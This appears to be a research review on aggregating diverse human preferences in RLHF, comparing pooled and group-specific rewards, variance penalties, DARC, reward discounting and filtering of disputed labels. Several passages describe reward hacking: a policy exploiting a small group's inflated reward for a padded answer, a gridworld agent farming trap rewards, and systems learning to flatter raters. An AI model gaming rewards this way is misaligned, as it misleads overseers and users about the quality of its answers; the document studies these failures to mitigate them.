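*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compared pooled and separate rewards on 971 choices by 60 simulated raters. Twenty raters preferred concise answers, twenty detailed ones and twenty technical ones. An algorithm sorted the raters into three clusters, which matched the true groups only moderately well, and each cluster got its own simple reward model.

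Separate rewards raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But much of the gain came from replacing a pooled model that was less accurate than random guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time. The paper describes one group as a majority and the others as minorities, although all three were the same size. The researchers didn't train a policy.

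The gain was much smaller with real annotators. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 people into two groups according to their choices between summaries of Reddit posts. A pooled reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the two groups' own models. All three were barely better than guessing, so they may have been too weak to pick up real differences.

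There may also have been few differences to find. In the sample of Reddit judgments that Halpern and colleagues used, an average of 84% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 63% in MultiPref. Researchers who simulate groups make them disagree sharply and consistently. Their experiments show that separate rewards can recover such differences, but not how often real users have them.

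### Who counts as a group

Every method that gives groups their own rewards needs a way to define the groups. Developers can use declared categories such as age or country, but Halpern and colleagues point out that these explain only part of the variation in people's preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait may still disagree sharply. Developers can instead group people by their choices, but then they have to decide how many groups to use and collect enough choices from each person.

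People's wishes may not form tidy groups. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, while fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Those who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each, so a value they left out may still matter to them. The two researchers who coded the answers agreed only moderately with each other.

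Many respondents also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request. This suggests a partial answer to the problem of defining groups, since a developer doesn't need to assign anyone to a permanent group if users can say what they want each time. Someone still has to choose the default, which matters most to people who don't know they can change it.

A tiny group can also determine the result when the policy is chosen to maximize the score of whoever is worst off. Suppose an eleventh person scores A, B and C at −5 and a strange answer D at −4, while everyone else scores D at −3. Always giving D raises the lowest score from −5 to −4, so everyone gets D. The eleventh person gains one point, while each of the eight people who could have had A loses five.

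The developer can prevent this by comparing each person's score with the best that person could get. With A, the eleventh person falls only 1 point short of their best score, whereas with D the other ten fall 5 points short. The policy can limit the largest shortfall to 2, the lowest possible value, by always giving C or by giving A and B equally often. The developer could also set a minimum group size, although this could exclude small groups with a serious complaint. The adjustable rules in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* offer a compromise between the average and the minimum.

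### A floor that no preference may override

Personalization gives people what they ask for, which may be flattery, confirmation of a false belief or help with mistreating someone. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small partly to avoid tailoring answers so closely that users never see another view. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an earlier proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which users can adjust a system as long as they respect certain community rules.

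Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, go further and argue that such limits should come first. They want developers to train AI systems for competence, within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Preferences could then affect only matters of presentation, such as language and formality, and real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, where no outside standard shows that one side is right.

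Kazeev and Phan's main argument is that many widespread preferences are harmful. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment, and a survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. A system that adapted to local views would help sustain such practices. They add that people often say they want accuracy but reward agreement, so a system trained on people's approval learns to flatter them.

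Critics reply that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each part can be judged by a standard other than popularity. Developers can check accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably and evenly a society applies its rules.

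This works well for factual accuracy, but the floor doesn't clearly exclude the harmful preferences that motivate it. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a system could accurately and honestly explain local attitudes to it. Competence might count against such punishment because it harms children's development, but Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which results matter. They also keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers. To set those limits, developers must decide which harms matter most, and people disagree about that too.

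A developer can combine a floor with any of the four alternatives to pooling by first removing answers that fall below it and then applying the chosen rule to the rest. Sorensen and colleagues allow such limits on what counts as reasonable. In the running example, a floor would exclude a version of A with a factual error, whatever its score, but it would not decide between A and B if both are accurate, honest and lawful.

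## Penalizing disagreement when the disagreement is about values

Penalizing disagreement makes sense as a guard against reward hacking, because when judges disagree, some may have found a fault that the others missed. But if the scores come from people who want different things, the same penalty can rule out an answer that most of them like without giving the minority the answer it wants.

### A veto over answers

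In the running example, a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives A a reward of −0.08 and C a reward of 0, so everyone gets C. If the ten judges are reward models and two have detected a fault in A, C is the right choice. If the other eight are right about A, the penalty rejects a good answer. With these scores, avoiding A is better on average only if the two are right more than half the time, unless a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good.

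If the ten judges are people, choosing C protects the two from an answer they dislike, but it also denies them B and denies the other eight A. No value of λ can make B win, because B has the same variance as A and a lower mean. The penalty therefore lets a minority block an answer but not obtain the one it wants.

The veto also depends on the size of the group. At λ = 0.5, the people who dislike A must make up about 19% of the judges before C wins. If only one person in ten dislikes A, it still has a reward of 0.88. The worst-case rule, by contrast, gives every individual a veto.

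A penalty on disagreement can even hurt the people it might seem to protect. Suppose all ten students score the college-advice chatbot's answer at 1. If the chatbot adds information about a grant for low-income students, the eight who don't qualify score the answer at 0.9 and the two who do score it at 5. The mean rises to 1.72, but the reward falls to 0.38 with the variance penalty and to 0.9 with the worst-case rule, so the chatbot omits the information under either rule. Under the pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues with β = 1, the reward rises to 1.12 and the chatbot keeps the information, because that formula mainly penalizes low scores.

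### Exploiting the easiest reward

Keeping a reward for every group creates a different risk, that the policy may exploit whichever reward is easiest to satisfy. Suppose the reward model for the two people wrongly gives a padded answer, D, a score of +10, while the model for the eight gives it 0. An average weighted by group size gives D a reward of 2, which is more than A's 1.2, so the policy learns to give everyone the padded answer. A rule that takes the highest group reward is even easier to exploit. MaxMin-RLHF removes the incentive to inflate a reward that is already high, but the policy may still exploit a small group's inaccurate reward model.

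The experiments on the three methods below don't test this risk. To test it, researchers could give each group its own gold model and train a separate reward model for each group, with less data for some groups than others. They could then optimize a policy against the combined reward and track each group's gold score. If one group's learned reward kept rising while its gold score fell, the policy would be exploiting that group's reward model.

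### Choosing the less divisive answer

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) penalizes disagreement when a system chooses among several answers, so the policy needs no retraining. It combines each answer's ratings using the same pessimistic formula as Hahami and colleagues. One version, DARC-ε, then takes all the answers that score close to the best and returns the one whose ratings vary least.

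They give two reasons for the penalty. The first is statistical, because a few widely spread ratings give a poor estimate of the average. This reason weakens as ratings accumulate, so the penalty it justifies would be a tenth as large with 500 raters as with five. The second is that people's disagreement is itself a risk to avoid. This reason doesn't weaken with more data, and it amounts to a value judgment, because it favours an answer that everyone finds acceptable over one that most people love and some hate.

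Developers seldom have several human ratings for each answer, so by default DARC estimates disagreement using models. A language model rewords the answer several times, a reward model scores each version, and the standard deviation of the scores serves as the estimate. It had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the spread in human ratings, or 0.41 after adjusting for the answer's length and average reward. Rewording can miss a reward hack because a padded answer usually stays padded. On prompts chosen to expose such flaws, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.57 when half of the rewrites also removed padding and flattery.

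In the main human test, five people rated each chosen answer from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Best-of-n | DARC-ε |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7.56 | 8.08 |
| Average standard deviation between raters | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average rating on the worst tenth of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 |

The average rating rose by 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts where people had disagreed least about the best-of-n answer, and by 1.04 points on the fifth where they had disagreed most. Some of this difference is expected, because widely spread ratings on a scale that ends at 10 usually include some low ones, which leaves more room for improvement.

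In the running example, penalizing a difference in taste lowers the average from 1.2 to 0. But DARC raised the average, so many of the answers it rejected were probably just worse. Some of the human disagreement in the study clearly came from faults in the answers, such as a probability calculation that stopped before the final number and code that appeared incomplete.

One political question came closer to a conflict of values. A user asked whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, was a violation against the American people. The best-of-n answer argued that the agency was unconstitutional, and the five raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC chose a calmer answer about the agency's legal role, which got 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The average rose from 5.0 to 7.2 (the paper's table gives 7.6, which doesn't match the five ratings). The rater who had given the forceful answer a 9 gave the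 calmer one a 7, while the rater who had given it a 1 gave the calmer one an 8.

This was a much better compromise than C. But the calmer answer also took a position, since it said the agency was lawful according to mainstream legal opinion. Penalizing disagreement is likely to favour mainstream positions, because fewer people object to them.

Zou and colleagues did not measure effects on minorities. Their figure covers the worst tenth of prompts, not people, so it can't show whether the same people do badly every time. They leave penalties tailored to particular groups for future work. Chua and colleagues warn that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one, and DARC does this for every prompt.

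### Discounting rewards that annotators dispute

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* applies a discount while the system learns. It assumes that a wide spread in annotators' rewards means the reward may be badly wrong. The score for an action is

μ/(1 + λ(½σ_m + ½σ_h))

where μ is the average of several estimates of the action's value, σ_m is the standard deviation of those estimates, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' rewards.

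In the main test, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid containing a goal and three traps. The traps gave a reward but counted as failures under the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, an agent using a standard learning method visited traps about 4,290 times. The agent with the discount visited them 274 times, or 93.6% less often, and its average reward was 1.2, compared with 166 for the standard agent. A large drop in reward was intended, because the standard agent had earned its reward from the traps. But reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, so the agent with the discount may not have reached it often.

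Another comparison separated the two sources of spread. Discounting only for the annotators' disagreement cut trap visits from about 16 to 9, while discounting only for the spread in the estimates cut them to 4. Using both discounts almost eliminated the visits.

The three annotators were computer programs designed to disagree about the traps. One scored the traps accurately, one scored them as moderately attractive, and one scored them erratically. This design made their disagreement a sign of error. None of the programs represented a person with different but legitimate wishes, so the experiment can't show how the discount would affect a minority.

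The formula's ranking also depends on where zero sits on the reward scale. If annotators are the only source of spread and λ = 5, the largest value in the paper's tests, A's mean of 1.2 and standard deviation of 1.6 give it a score of 1.2/5 = 0.24, which beats C's 0. If we add 1 to all the scores annotators gave, A gets 2.2/5 = 0.44 and C gets 1, so C wins. Division also brings negative values closer to zero, so disagreement raises B's score from −1.2 to −0.24.

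### Leaving disputed answers out of training

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ignore disputed answers instead of penalizing them. Two language models rate each answer against a rubric. If their ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the answer receives the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. Because GRPO scores answers relative to their group's average, the disputed answer has no effect on training.

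They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Training on the plain average of two judges gave a score of 0.307, and dropping disputed answers raised it to 0.347. Training on the best of five single judges gave 0.339. When they used a different pair of judges and gave more weight to the more confident one, dropping disputed answers raised the score from 0.330 to 0.364.

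The benefit was sensitive to the threshold, as the scores on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions show.

| Largest difference allowed, as a share of the scale | Answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 0.314 |
| 35% | 2% | 0.273 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.330 |
| 25% | 9% | 0.301 |
| 15% | 14% | 0.251 |

Only one of the four thresholds did better than dropping nothing. Because the pattern is irregular, chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gain. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the best version scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, which is not a significant difference over five training runs.

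Liu and colleagues assume that strong disagreement makes the judges' average unreliable, but not that the answer is bad, so they filter the answer out instead of penalizing it. When two judges have caught a real fault, a penalty would teach the policy to avoid that answer, but dropping it teaches the policy nothing. They acknowledge that their filter could discard cases where one judge correctly notices a safety problem.

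The study had no data on groups of people. If the two judges represented people with opposing tastes, dropping A and B would mean the policy still gave each about as often as before training. That might suit a minority better than pooling, but only if the starting model already gave the minority's preferred answer reasonably often.

### People without a settled preference

Human disagreement can also come from people who have no stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on survey research going back to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that looked random. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate, although the two mean the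 same thing.

The paper looked for similar instability in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, a collection of conversations unrelated to the reward model of the same name, the same person's ratings of nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people judged how harmful a prompt was, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases, but some of the paired prompts differed in meaning. Among pairs with the same meaning, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

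The researchers then examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same PRISM exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose the labels partly by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. These proportions cover only people who had already contradicted themselves, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

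The paper recommends excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. The two usual responses to disagreement don't suit them. A penalty on spread would treat the greeting as controversial, and using separate rewards might put the same person in different groups on different days.

However, excluding inconsistent annotators can push the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings, because someone who gives almost every prompt 100 will look consistent, while someone who weighs each case has more room to vary. A consistency filter could therefore remove people with nuanced views along with careless ones. Demographic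 and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, and PluriHarms leaves open whether filtering produces better reward models.

### Finding out what a split means

Collecting more labels from different people gives a better estimate of how much opinions vary, but doesn't show why they vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds two yes-or-no labels for each answer, one for whether its value exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold. If 84% of the labels for similar answers are "yes" at a threshold of 0 and 16% are "yes" at a threshold of 2, a normal distribution that fits them must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. That spread could still come from differences in taste, carelessness or a fault that only some people noticed.

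Annotator identities show whether the same people keep dissenting, but a developer can misread that pattern too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a reliability, which is higher when the person's choices follow the shared reward more closely. In the running example, such a model would give the two people who always choose B a reliability near zero, as if they were guessing, even though a retest would show that they choose B consistently. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest checking whether disagreement follows annotators' backgrounds. If it does, that would also be evidence against carelessness.

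Retests can't reveal whether annotators understood the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both will answer consistently when retested. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to detect such differences. If there are any, the developer should clarify the question before fitting separate rewards.

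A consistent dissenter may also have found a mistake, and written reasons can help identify such cases. When a user in the DARC study asked for the third verse of a pop song, the best-of-n answer got ratings of 3, 5, 6, 3 and 6. One of the raters who gave it a 3 objected that the song has no third verse, and the other raised copyright concerns. A developer could show these objections to the other raters and ask them to reconsider. If they lower their ratings, they had probably missed a fault. If they understand the objections and keep their ratings, a difference in values is more likely.

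| What the developer finds | Likely cause | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The same person changes their answer on a retest | No settled preference, or carelessness | Give the label less weight |
| People are consistent but interpret the criterion differently | An unclear question | Rewrite the question |
| People change their ratings when they see an objection | A fault that some had missed | Penalize the answer |
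| People understand each other's reasons and still disagree | Different values or tastes | Keep separate rewards |

### Separating uncertainty from differences between groups

Once a developer knows which people want different things, the penalty can apply to uncertainty alone. The variance of a set of scores has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' means

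If A's ten scores come from people, all of the variance of 2.56 lies between the two groups, because the members of each group agree about A. If the scores come from ten reward models trained to predict one group's judgments, all of it lies within that group's ensemble of models. A developer could train an ensemble for each group and penalize only the variance within each ensemble. If the models in each ensemble agreed, the reward would stay at +2 for A in the group of eight and for B in the group of two, so the system could still give each group what it wants.

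None of the three methods above makes this separation. Making it might also reduce the exploitation of an easy reward. If the small group's reward models gave the padded answer D an average of 10 with a variance of 30, a penalty with λ = 0.5 would lower that group's reward for D to −5. The penalty wouldn't work if all the models overrated padding equally. A small group also has fewer comparisons, so its reward models may disagree about good answers as well as bad ones. The penalty would then fall most heavily on the answers that group wants. More comparisons from the group's own members would reduce this penalty.
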